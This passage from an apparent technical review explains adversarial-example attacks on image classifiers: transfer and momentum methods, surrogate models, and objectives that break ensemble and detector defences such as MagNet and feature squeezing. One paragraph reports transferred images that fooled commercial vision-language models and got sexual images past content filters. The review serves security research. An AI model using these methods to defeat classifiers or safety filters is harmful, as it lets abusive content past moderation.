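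Other methods try to stop the attack from exploiting quirks of the source. Momentum, for example, changes PGD so that each step depends on past gradients as well as the current one. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, give the standard form:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇L(xₙ, y) / ‖∇L(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = Proj( xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁) )

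The division scales every gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. μ sets how much of the earlier gradients the attack retains. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, its contributions cancel, but if the sign stays the same, they add up to a large total. This makes the attack's direction steadier, so it is less likely to get stuck on a poor local peak.

Input variation has a similar purpose. At each step, the attacker resizes and pads the image at random, or averages the gradient over several copies with the pixel values scaled down. Another version mixes in small portions of images from other classes. A change that works on all these variants probably doesn't depend on exactly how one network processes one arrangement of pixels. Attackers can combine these methods with momentum and several source models.

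Other attacks look for flat optima. An example on a narrow peak of the source model's loss can fail on a slightly different model, whose peak may be elsewhere, but a small shift matters less on a broad plateau. RAP finds the point near the current example where the attack works worst and improves the result there. PGN penalises steep gradients around the example.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments that established why examples transfer date from 2014 to 2019 and used small images or simple models. The more recent attacks also cross between quite different architectures. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* combines the ideas behind RAP and PGN in an attack called AFA. Zhang and colleagues made untargeted examples from 1,000 photographs using a single source, the convolutional network Inception-v3, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. They compared AFA with several earlier attacks,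 including GI-MI, a refinement of the momentum method:

| Attack | Six other convolutional networks | A vision transformer | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 56.3–67.6% | 20.4% | 9.8–30.6% |
| RAP | 69.5–84.5% | 23.7% | 8.3–34.8% |
| PGN | 81.6–90.5% | 50.7% | 46.2–71.3% |
| AFA | 87.7–95.4% | 56.7% | 50.9–75.7% |

The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, is built quite differently from the source, and transfer to it is still much weaker. But results depend heavily on the attack. Tests with RAP alone would suggest that the adversarially trained networks stop at least 65% of transferred examples, yet AFA fools three of the four more than 70% of the time. The inventors ran these comparisons themselves, at twice the distortion limit typical for CIFAR-10.

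Zhang and colleagues also tried AFA on nine other defences. The examples succeeded 91.3% of the time against random resizing and padding, 89.8% against the colour reduction used in feature squeezing, and 87.6% against JPEG compression. If they used the same examples against each defence, at least 68% fooled all three, although the attack was not designed to get around any of these defences. Because the attack was untargeted, the three might still have given different wrong labels, and a system that compared their answers could have detected the attack. Success rates were considerably lower against two other defences: 43.1% against a denoiser that compares the network's outputs for clean and altered images during training, and 44.0% against randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input.

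Tao and colleagues report a further gain from replacing the sign function in the momentum attack with one that scales each pixel's step according to its accumulated momentum. They claim that one variant transfers better than any other optimisation-based attack they know of.

Transfer also works against commercial systems whose parameters and architecture the attacker doesn't know. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using several public CLIP models as sources. CLIP models represent images and captions in a common form, with matching pairs close together. The altered images caused GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 to describe or judge something other than what a person would see. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or to get sexual images past content filters, success rates ranged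 from 22% to 100% across six models.

Zhang and colleagues used plain PGD against a group of source models, much as in 2016. They chose this method to show the least that an attacker could achieve. They also regard their success rates as lower bounds because an attacker can usually try several versions of an image privately and publish only one that works.

They distinguish these misrecognition attacks from images designed to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions, which transfer much less reliably. They think misrecognition attacks transfer better because these exploit low-level visual representations that different architectures share. If they are right, a second vision-language model, even one built by another company, may be a poor check on what the first one recognises in an image. Success rates for individual models can't settle this because they don't measure how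 often the same image fools several models at once.

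## Surrogate models: attacking a copy of the defended system

An attacker who can't see a system's parameters can build a copy of it, called a surrogate or substitute model. He knows all of the surrogate's parameters, so he can use its gradients to run a white-box attack on it, then submit the adversarial example to the real system. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, base this strategy on the transfer of adversarial examples between models trained for the same task.

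Many transfer attacks start from an ordinary, undefended model. A surrogate instead imitates a particular target, and can include that target's defences. An attacker who knows how the defender built the system can train their own version on similar data without querying the target. Otherwise, the attacker can query the target and train a substitute to give the same answers.

### MagNet's secret autoencoders

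*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed a combined defence whose security depends on the attacker not knowing its parameters. The defence protects an image classifier with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Because the autoencoders are trained only on ordinary images, they reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly.

Some of the autoencoders serve as detectors, which compare the image x with its reconstruction AE(x) and reject x if the difference exceeds a threshold τ. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen add two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x). The defence rejects an image if any detector does. An image that passes them all goes through one more autoencoder, the reformer, and the classifier labels only the reconstruction. The reformer is meant to undo a slight alteration by moving the image back towards ordinary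 images.

MagNet's detectors and reformer work best against different attacks. Meng and Chen first tested them with static attacks, using Carlini–Wagner examples made against the unprotected classifier. The reformer corrected most of the low-confidence examples, whose changes are small, and the detectors caught most of the high-confidence ones. Both were weaker at intermediate confidence, but MagNet still rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 examples at every confidence level. When Meng and Chen attacked the reformer with full knowledge of its parameters, every attack succeeded.

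They concluded that defending against white-box attackers was too hard for the time being and aimed to stop grey-box attackers instead. Their plan was to train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session, or even for each image. They took the idea from cryptography, where a good cipher is secure because there are too many possible keys to try. To make the autoencoders differ, they trained n of them together to minimise

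Σᵢ MSE( x, AEᵢ(x) ) − α · Σᵢ MSE( AEᵢ(x), A(x) )

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two images and A(x) is the average of all n reconstructions. The first sum is small when the reconstructions are faithful. The second enters with a minus sign, so training also favours reconstructions that differ from the average. The constant α, which they set to 0.2, controls how much this difference counts.

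Meng and Chen tested random selection of the reformer on CIFAR-10, with eight autoencoders to choose from. Adversarial examples made against one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about zero if MagNet used that autoencoder, but accuracy stayed above 90% with any of the others. When MagNet chose at random, accuracy was between 80% and 82%. This is consistent with the attacker guessing the right autoencoder one time in eight, since 7/8 of 92.5% is about 81%.

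Meng and Chen did not test the obvious attack, which was to fool all the autoencoders at once. They had written that an attacker would need to do this, but they made each example against only one autoencoder. They also set κ to 0, so each example barely crossed the decision boundary, and they removed the detectors because the attack they used could handle only one network.

### Thirty-two copies against sixteen

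Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, carried out the missing attack. Their attacker knows the classifier's parameters and MagNet's design, but not the parameters of the defender's 16 autoencoders. He trains 32 of his own, uses them as detectors and reformers, and solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

where

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

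ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The first penalty is the usual Carlini–Wagner penalty, computed on the image after each reformer Rⱼ has processed it and summed over all the reformers. It keeps falling until the target class t leads by κ whichever reformer processes the image. The second penalty adds up how far each detector's score Dⱼ exceeds its threshold τⱼ, and is zero once all the local detectors accept the image. A binary search sets the constants c and d together.

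Using many autoencoders keeps the attack from relying on the peculiarities of any one. The defender's autoencoders come from the same training procedure as the attacker's and differ from them mainly by chance. If an altered image fools 90% of the autoencoders this procedure could produce, it has only about a 3% chance of fooling 32 drawn at random, so an image that fools all 32 probably fools more than 90%. This calculation overestimates how well the attack will work on the defender's autoencoders, because the attacker fits the image to the same 32, but the error shrinks as the attacker uses more of them.

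Carlini and Wagner also left two safety margins. They set κ to 1, which gives the target class a small lead after each local reformer, so it can lose some of that lead with the defender's reformer and still win. They also set their detectors to reject 1% of clean images, whereas the defender's reject only 0.1%. If, say, 1% of clean images score above 0.04 and 0.1% score above 0.05, the attacker aims for a score below 0.04, and the defender's detector will still accept the image if its score is up to 0.01 higher than the attacker's.

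They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a random wrong label as the target each time:

| Dataset | System | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet therefore raised the necessary distortion by 37% on MNIST and by 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected tuning to lower the distortion further. But they trained both the attacker's and the defender's autoencoders from the same design, about as close a match as a real attacker could hope for.

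The result also shows a weakness in the comparison with ciphers. An attacker who trains a different autoencoder from the defender's still learns most of what he needs, because it behaves much like the defender's, whereas even a nearly correct key for a good cipher reveals nothing. Choosing at random among 16 autoencoders doesn't help either if the same image fools nearly all of them.

Carlini and Wagner didn't attack MagNet's detectors and reformers separately, so the experiment can't show whether combining them made MagNet stronger than the better of the two alone. In the same paper, they made this comparison for another defence, using an ordinary white-box attack. That defence combines training on noisy images with a limit on how strongly each unit in the network can respond. On MNIST, fooling the undefended network required a distortion of 2.04, compared with 2.66 for noisy training alone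 and 2.58 for the full combination. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.56, 0.66 and 0.67. Limiting the units' responses therefore added essentially nothing to noisy training.

### Why copy the defence as well as the classifier

An attacker who knows only the classifier could make adversarial examples against it and hope that they also get past the defence. MagNet makes this difficult because the usual way to improve transfer, a larger κ, helps the changes survive the reformer's reconstruction but also makes the detectors more likely to flag the image. With a copy of the defence, the attacker can search for the rare changes that survive reconstruction without being flagged. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security test the defence with examples made against a copy of it.

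*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how often attacks succeed without such a copy. Lu and colleagues crafted adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, then tested them on a MagNet they had trained themselves. Ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples succeeded at most 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is much worse for MagNet than Meng and Chen's results, which Lu and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce.

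They then tried an attack called EAD, which minimises

c · ℓ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁

where the last term is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, multiplied by a constant β. At each step, EAD restores any pixel whose change is no larger than β to its original value and shrinks all the other changes by β. This removes small changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates the attack on a few. With this one extra term, about 90% of the examples got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, although the attacker had no idea that MagNet was there.

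An attacker could defeat MagNet without a copy, but needed less distortion with one. The best EAD results required an average L2 distortion of about 2.8 on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.25 and 0.45 for the attack with local autoencoders. The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because Lu and colleagues accepted any wrong label, while Carlini and Wagner had to produce a chosen one. The comparison is rough, however, because each group trained its own version of MagNet.

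### Copies of five detectors

In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner had already tried grey-box attacks in which the attacker also lacked the exact training data. They note that this test is worthwhile only if a static attack fails and a white-box attack succeeds. If a static attack works, the attacker doesn't need a copy, and if a white-box attack fails, an attack through a copy will too. They report the test for five of the ten detectors.

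Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence by Grosse and colleagues, who retrain the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. They split the MNIST training set in half, trained the attacker's version on one half and the defender's on the other, and made adversarial examples against the attacker's version. The examples fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3. When they repeated the procedure with no defence on either side, the success rate was also 98%, with a distortion of 5.1. They got the same results against Gong's detector.

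These figures show the effects of secrecy and the defence separately. An attacker who knew all the parameters needed a distortion of 2.05 without the defence and 2.26 with it. Hiding the parameters of an undefended classifier multiplied the required distortion by about two and a half, and adding Grosse's defence to the hidden classifier raised it by only another 4%.

In the attack on Metzen's detector, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Low-confidence examples made against his copy fooled the defender's detector 84% of the time. High-confidence examples fooled it 98% of the time but required 28% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner report these figures for MNIST, although Metzen's detector was designed for CIFAR-10.

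Feinman's detector, which flags inputs whose activations fall in sparse regions, was even easier to copy. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training images and the attacker the remaining 5%. The attacker estimated the density from that 5%, and the attack succeeded with no more distortion than a white-box attack had needed. This is not very surprising, because even the white-box attack had estimated the density from only 100 randomly chosen training images.

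The fifth detector, also by Feinman and colleagues, measures how much a network's outputs vary under dropout. A white-box attacker can't know which units dropout will switch off, so Carlini and Wagner optimised each example against a sample of networks with different units missing, a method they later used on MagNet. The attack on the detector succeeded 98% of the time, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. They considered this detector the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, though people still couldn't see the changes on CIFAR-10.

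When the same kind of examples were made on MNIST against a copy trained on different data, 90% transferred to the defender's network. Increasing the distortion by 15% raised the rate to 98%. Random choice makes a white-box attack harder because the examples must work on many networks. An attacker with only a copy already has to make such examples, so random choice adds little difficulty.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

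The experiments so far assume that the attacker knows the defence's design. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to proceed without this knowledge, using only the label that the target returns for each input. The attacker

1. collects a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit;
2. picks an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images;
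3. asks the target to label every input in the set;
4. trains the substitute on these labels;
5. adds a new input for each one in the set, and goes back to step 3.

The difficulty lies in choosing the new inputs. Asking about every possible image is out of the question, and when Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, the substitute failed to learn. Their solution, called Jacobian-based data augmentation, uses the substitute itself. For an input x that the target has labelled y, the new input is

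x + λ · sign( ∇F_y(x) )

where F_y is the substitute's output for class y and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. This moves x in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, which is where another label from the target tells the attacker most about the boundary. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues tried this in 2016 on MetaMind, a company whose online service trained classifiers from uploaded data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and received a classifier that was about 95% accurate, but no information about its architecture or training. Starting from 150 other MNIST images, they trained a substitute that was right 81% of the time. When they moved every pixel by up to 0.3 in the direction given by the substitute's gradient, MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the altered images wrong. They then repeated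 the experiment with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute was right only 67% of the time, yet its adversarial examples still fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time.

A substitute can therefore be a poor classifier and still a good basis for attack. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy, or better. The attacker needs a model whose output changes in the same directions as the target's, and training one seems to take much less data than training an accurate classifier.

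The same method, with logistic regression models as substitutes, fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the method works on targets that have no gradients, such as decision trees, because only the substitute has to be differentiable. A defender therefore gains little by hiding or breaking the target's gradients.

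These success rates make the attacks look stronger than they were. Papernot and colleagues had ordered all three classifiers themselves, so they didn't attack any the companies used in their own products. They also made large changes to the images. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distortion of up to 8.4, nearly four times what Carlini and Wagner needed against MagNet.

An ensemble that returns a single label looks like any other classifier to this kind of attacker, and he could treat a rejection as one more label. But if he can see the outputs of the separate parts, he can copy each one. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) did this in *Stochastic Substitute Training* to SafetyNet, which combines a detector with a rule that rejects any image whose second most likely class is more than a quarter as likely as the first. The detector rounds its inputs to a few fixed values, so an attacker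 can't get useful gradients from it.

Hashemi and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees the classifier's logits and the detector's score, but doesn't know which layer the detector reads. They added random noise of various strengths to the images they wanted to alter, sent the noisy copies to SafetyNet, and trained two substitutes to reproduce the logits and a third to reproduce the detector's score from the raw pixels. They then attacked the substitutes, checking each candidate against the real system as they went. On their reimplementation of SafetyNet for MNIST, 98 of 100 images got past both the detector and the rule, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.37.

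Random noise had failed for Papernot and colleagues but worked here, probably because logits contain much more information than labels. A little noise rarely changes the label but always shifts the logits, and those shifts show how the target behaves around the image. On an undefended MNIST network, a substitute trained with noise produced adversarial examples with a mean distortion of 1.57, compared with 3.10 without noise and 1.25 for a white-box attack.

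### Direct queries and the state of research in 2026

Substitutes are no longer the leading method when the attacker can see scores and send many queries. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, trace the change to a 2017 attack that estimated the target's gradients directly and outperformed substitutes. An attacker estimates a gradient by changing the input slightly and calculating the slope from the change in scores. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reports that such attacks succeeded about as often as the best white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also worked on classifiers hosted by the company Clarifai.

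Defenders have responded by falsifying the scores. One defence that Fu and colleagues studied, called AAA, leaves the predicted label alone but changes the reported lead of its score over the next class's. An attack of this kind normally keeps any change that reduces the lead. AAA reports a growing lead at some points where the true lead is shrinking, so the attacker discards changes that would have helped. Fu and colleagues got around this by making the attack switch between keeping changes that reduce the reported lead and keeping changes that increase it, whenever it stops making progress. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut the accuracy of a network protected by AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%.

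Their own defence makes the reported lead jump between a rising and a falling curve at short intervals, so that the attacker can't tell which way to go. They report that it withstands their adaptive attacks better than AAA does, though nobody else was involved in those tests. They also say it doesn't hinder attackers who use only labels, so it shouldn't hinder the method of Papernot and colleagues. Nor can it affect an attacker who retrains a known design without sending queries.

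Surrogates also remain useful against systems that allow few queries or that outsiders cannot copy closely. For example, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used public CLIP models as surrogates to attack commercial models.

### What secrecy is worth

MagNet's autoencoders were almost the kind of replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows, since the defender can train new ones and the attack didn't recover the old ones. The attack succeeded because an image that fools one set of autoencoders usually fools another, so replacing them after an attack would hardly help.

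Tests on Grosse's defence show that keeping parameters secret still has some value. But most of that value came from hiding the classifier, and it doesn't depend on having several defences. It also disappears if the parameters leak or the defender built the system on a public model.

Limiting the number of queries is useful against some attackers. Hashemi and colleagues used 2,100 noisy versions of each of 100 images for their substitute on the undefended network, or 210,000 in all. A service that compares new queries with earlier ones would probably notice such a flood of near-duplicates, and Fu and colleagues cite several recent defences that look for attacks in the query history. Papernot and colleagues were more economical. To stop the set from doubling every round, they let it grow normally for σ rounds and then added only k new inputs per round. After ρ rounds, n starting images require

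n · 2^σ + k · (ρ − σ)

queries instead of n · 2^ρ. With 100 starting images, three normal rounds and 400 new inputs in each later round, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They report that this doesn't significantly reduce the substitute's accuracy. A limit therefore has to be strict to stop such an attacker, and it offers no protection against one who trains his copy without querying the target.

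The defender can also hope that the attacker's copy is poor. When Papernot and colleagues tried nine architectures as substitutes for one MNIST network, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% at a distortion of 0.4 per pixel. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and leaving out the convolutional layers lowered the rate most. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited, but this difference would matter to an attacker who has only one try.

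An attacker can often make up for such a mismatch by training several copies. Hashemi and colleagues showed this on a CIFAR-10 network with a defence that converts each pixel into a string of zeros and ones. Attacks using any one of four copies succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of about 3.5. Using all four together raised the success rate to 100% and lowered the mean distortion to 2.79. The researchers suspect that each copy matches the target's decision boundary well around some images and badly around others.

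Their method worked less well on Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with the closest one that a separately trained image generator can produce. This removes much of the noise the attacker adds, so many different queries reach the classifier as nearly the same image and reveal little. Attacks using substitutes trained on Defense-GAN's outputs succeeded on only 12 of 15 images, with a mean distortion of 4.00. Hashemi and colleagues then trained a substitute on noisy MNIST images with their ordinary labels, without querying Defense-GAN during training. They tested each example against the real system while making it, and kept it only if it fooled the system three times in a row. This worked on all 100 images they tried, with a lower mean distortion of 3.23, and Defense-GAN's own detector accepted every example.

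## Attack objectives that cover every member at once

A white-box attacker can write an objective that is lowest when the whole ensemble gives the answer he wants, then run the same gradient descent as he would against a single network. He doesn't have to attack one member and hope that the example transfers to the others. The form of the objective depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs.

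He et al. wrote attack objectives that cover every member at once for three ensembles with different decision rules. They drew 100 test images at random from each dataset, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and altered the rest with the Carlini–Wagner method, adapting its penalty to each ensemble. Each adversarial example took at most three minutes to make.

The reported distortions are upper limits on the smallest distortion that would succeed. An adversarial example at a distance of 2 proves that the nearest one is no further away than 2, but a better attack might find one at 1.5. A comparison between two defences can therefore mislead if the attack worked better on one of them.

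### Feature squeezing: three versions of an image must agree

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's probabilities for an image, a colour-reduced version and a smoothed version. Reducing the colours to b bits rounds each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, so one bit leaves only black and white. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The image's score is the largest L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between any two of the three lists of probabilities. This distance is 0 if two lists are identical and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. The detector flags the image if its score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.3076 on MNIST.

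Static attacks rarely got past the feature-squeezing detector. On a test set with equal numbers of clean images and adversarial ones from two early attacks, it was right 99.74% of the time. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), in which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed the defence, left adaptive attackers for future work.

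Colour reduction is difficult for an adaptive attacker because rounding hides small changes and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. He and colleagues got around this by running the optimiser on the network without the rounding. After each step, they rounded the image and checked whether the classifier misclassified it. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. Smoothing was simpler because they could treat the median filter as part of the network.

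Against the full detector, they ran two copies of the network side by side, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave the gradients of both equal weight. The colour-reduced version played no part in the gradient. They included it only when they computed the score, and they kept only images that the classifier got wrong and that scored below the threshold. Each attack in the table succeeded on every image:

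| Defence | Mean L2 distortion, MNIST | Mean L2 distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the full detector required 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. He et al. point out that MNIST is unusually well suited to this defence, because squeezing hardly changes clean digits that are already nearly black and white and contain large uniform areas. On CIFAR-10, fooling the full detector required 36% less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone, and the adversarial images even had a lower average detector score than the clean ones (0.168 against 0.225).

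An ensemble in which any member can block an attack can't be easier to evade than one of its members, but feature squeezing doesn't combine its defences this way. When colour reduction is the only defence, the attacker must make the classifier mislabel the colour-reduced image. The full detector only requires the three lists of probabilities to be close. Suppose the classifier rates an altered picture of a cat as 55% dog and 45% cat, and the colour-reduced version as 45% dog and 55% cat. The distance between the two lists is 0.2, so this pair wouldn't trigger the detector, and the system answers "dog" although the classifier still gets the colour-reduced version right.

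An image that scores below the threshold can change label after colour reduction only when the classifier is unsure. For the top class to change, the distance between the probability lists before and after colour reduction must be at least as large as the gap between the top two probabilities in the first list. If the wrong label "dog" leads by more than 0.3076, any image that scores below the threshold also fools the classifier after colour reduction. He et al. say they were looking for images that the classifier labels the same way with and without squeezing, and every such image also fools the classifier when colour reduction is the only defence.

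The more likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is therefore that 0.945 overstates the strength of colour reduction. Closer adversarial images probably existed, but the attack on colour reduction alone didn't find them because it relied on the optimiser happening to produce images that were still misclassified after rounding. In the combined attack, the gradient from the smoothed copy may have helped by favouring changes that survive processing, though nobody tested this.

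The measured distortion can depend heavily on the attack used. A second attack in the same work searched only among images that were already rounded. It needed an average distortion of about 7.5 against one-bit colour reduction on MNIST, nearly twice the 3.86 that the first attack needed against the same defence. The 23% gain on MNIST is likewise a difference between two upper limits on the distortion needed, so a better attack on either defence could make it larger or smaller.

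Attackers may not need an objective written for the detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks get past the full detector once they are made stronger. For one of them, a variant of PGD that starts from the original image, a larger limit on the change to each pixel was enough. The paper describes the visible distortion as minimal.

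### Specialists+1: eleven classifiers must agree

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017), Abbasi and Gagné listed the classes that accounted for 80% of a network's mistakes on each digit under a simple attack, which changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. For each list, they trained one specialist on the listed classes and another on the rest. They also added a generalist for all ten digits.

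Every class is in exactly one of each digit's two groups, so ten specialists and the generalist can recognise it. If all eleven agree on a class, the system averages their outputs and ignores the other ten specialists. Otherwise at least one member must be wrong, and the system averages all 21. Disagreement lowers the answer's confidence, and the system can reject low-confidence answers. Abbasi and Gagné found that this worked against three static attacks.

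An adaptive attacker who wants the label t needs those eleven votes. He and colleagues therefore added up the penalties of all the classifiers that can recognise t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

The sum leaves out the ten specialists whose classes don't include t, because the system ignores them once the other eleven agree. Without the lower limit −κ in the Carlini–Wagner penalty, the attack could keep reducing the sum by raising the target's lead in a classifier it had already fooled, while another still gave the right answer. With κ = 0, a fooled classifier contributes nothing, and the gradient comes only from those not yet fooled.

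The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, with a mean distortion of 2.50. In the preprint of their paper, He and colleagues report this as 81.2% more than for a single classifier. That percentage matches a comparison with 1.38, the distortion they had measured on the undefended network in the feature-squeezing experiment. But the attack on the undefended network appears to have been untargeted, whereas the attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen label. An untargeted attack can produce whichever wrong class is nearest, so part of the 81.2% reflects a harder task. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on another undefended MNIST network needed a distortion of 2.05, which would reduce the difference to about 22%.

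For the workshop version, He and colleagues made the comparison fairer. Both attacks were now targeted, and each had to reach at least the system's average confidence on clean images, which was above 99.9% for the ensemble and just under 99.9% for the single classifier. Fooling the ensemble required a distortion of 3.87, only 6% more than the 3.65 required for the single classifier.

Eleven flat boundaries with equal margins and perpendicular normals would have multiplied the required distortion by √11, or about 3.3. In the same model, a 6% increase corresponds to normals about 28° apart. This angle is only a rough guide, because real boundaries curve and the specialists' margins surely differ, but it suggests that training classifiers on different groups of digits did little to change the direction in which an attacker has to move an image.

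The design didn't help much even with the mistakes it was built around. In 33 of the attacks, the random target was a class that the original digit is often mistaken for under attack. These attacks needed a mean distortion of 3.06, less than the overall average. Such mistakes are probably common because the classes lie close together, and adding specialists doesn't move them apart. He et al. didn't test the CIFAR-10 version, because its networks were so inaccurate that the ensemble's predictions had low confidence even on clean images.

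*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) reports a more favourable result for another ensemble of specialists, which uses a simple voting rule and was trained without adversarial examples. White-box attacks succeeded considerably less often against it than against a single network or an ensemble of generalists. Both findings can be right, because He and colleagues let the distortion grow until every attack succeeded, while an attack with a fixed distortion limit will succeed less often if the ensemble raises the required distortion even slightly. The success rate also drops if the attack objective doesn't fit the voting rule. A better way to compare the two designs would be to measure the distortion required by an attack that sums the penalties of all the relevant specialists.

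### Three detectors: rejection as an extra class

Against a veto, the attacker has to make the classifier wrong and keep every detector quiet. For their veto, He and colleagues used the highest of the three detectors' scores, which is positive if any of them flags the input:

D(x) = max{D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x)}

They then treated rejection as one more class the system can choose. With N ordinary classes and logits F(x)ᵢ, they defined a new classifier G:

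G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max F(x)ᵢ

The subscript n + 1 stands for the extra class N + 1. Suppose an image has the logits 5, 2 and 1. If D = −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is less than 5, so the image passes and keeps its label. If D = 0.3, the extra class has a logit of 1.3 × 5 = 6.5, which is more than 5, so the system rejects the image. The extra class ties with the largest original logit at D = 0, where the veto changes its decision. The attacker can run an ordinary targeted attack on G, and any image that G assigns to the target class has fooled the classifier and all three detectors.

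The Carlini–Wagner penalty acts on the classifier or the detectors, depending on which still blocks the attack. Suppose the target class has a logit of 4, "cat" has a logit of 7 and D = −0.5. The extra class then has a logit of only 3.5, so the penalty is 7 − 4 = 3 and the attack works on the classifier. If the target class later leads with a logit of 6 but D has risen to 0.3, the extra class has a logit of 7.8. The penalty is then 7.8 − 6 = 1.8, and the attack has to lower D. Because D is the maximum of the detector scores, the gradient reflects only the highest-scoring detector at each step. The attack on MagNet instead summed the excess scores of all its detectors, so it worked against every detector that still flagged the image.

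The construction requires the largest logit to be positive. If it is −1 and D = 0.3, the extra class gets −1.3 and loses, so G accepts an image that a detector has flagged. If D = −0.5, the extra class gets −0.5 and wins, although no detector flagged the image. An attacker can avoid this problem by first adding the same large number to all the logits, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

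Carlini and Wagner had devised this function for single detectors. They multiplied by the largest logit to keep G mostly linear, so that one constant c would work throughout the search. With this function, adding Gong's detector raised the distortion needed on MNIST only from 2.05 to 2.31. But the same construction failed against Feinman's dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. That detector calculates its score from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the extra class and succeeded with an attack that sums ordinary penalties over many sampled networks. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked strong against adaptive attacks.

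Evading the veto of three detectors on CIFAR-10 took He and colleagues a mean distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network. They report this as a 60% increase and say that people still couldn't see the change. They also write that evading the veto takes only slightly more distortion than evading its strongest detector, but they give no figures for the individual detectors.

Carlini and Wagner's earlier measurements can't fill this gap. Metzen's detector alone had raised the distortion they needed on CIFAR-10 by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and Gong's had raised it by less than 5%. Feinman's was useless there, because it rated 80% of ordinary adversarial examples as more typical than the images they came from. The veto raised the distortion by a somewhat larger percentage than Metzen's detector did, but the resulting distance was smaller, which is impossible for a veto that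 includes the same detector. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some other way, such as the exact networks or the choice of target. The evidence that the veto is easy to evade is much better than the evidence that it is no stronger than its best member.

### A vote attacked through an average

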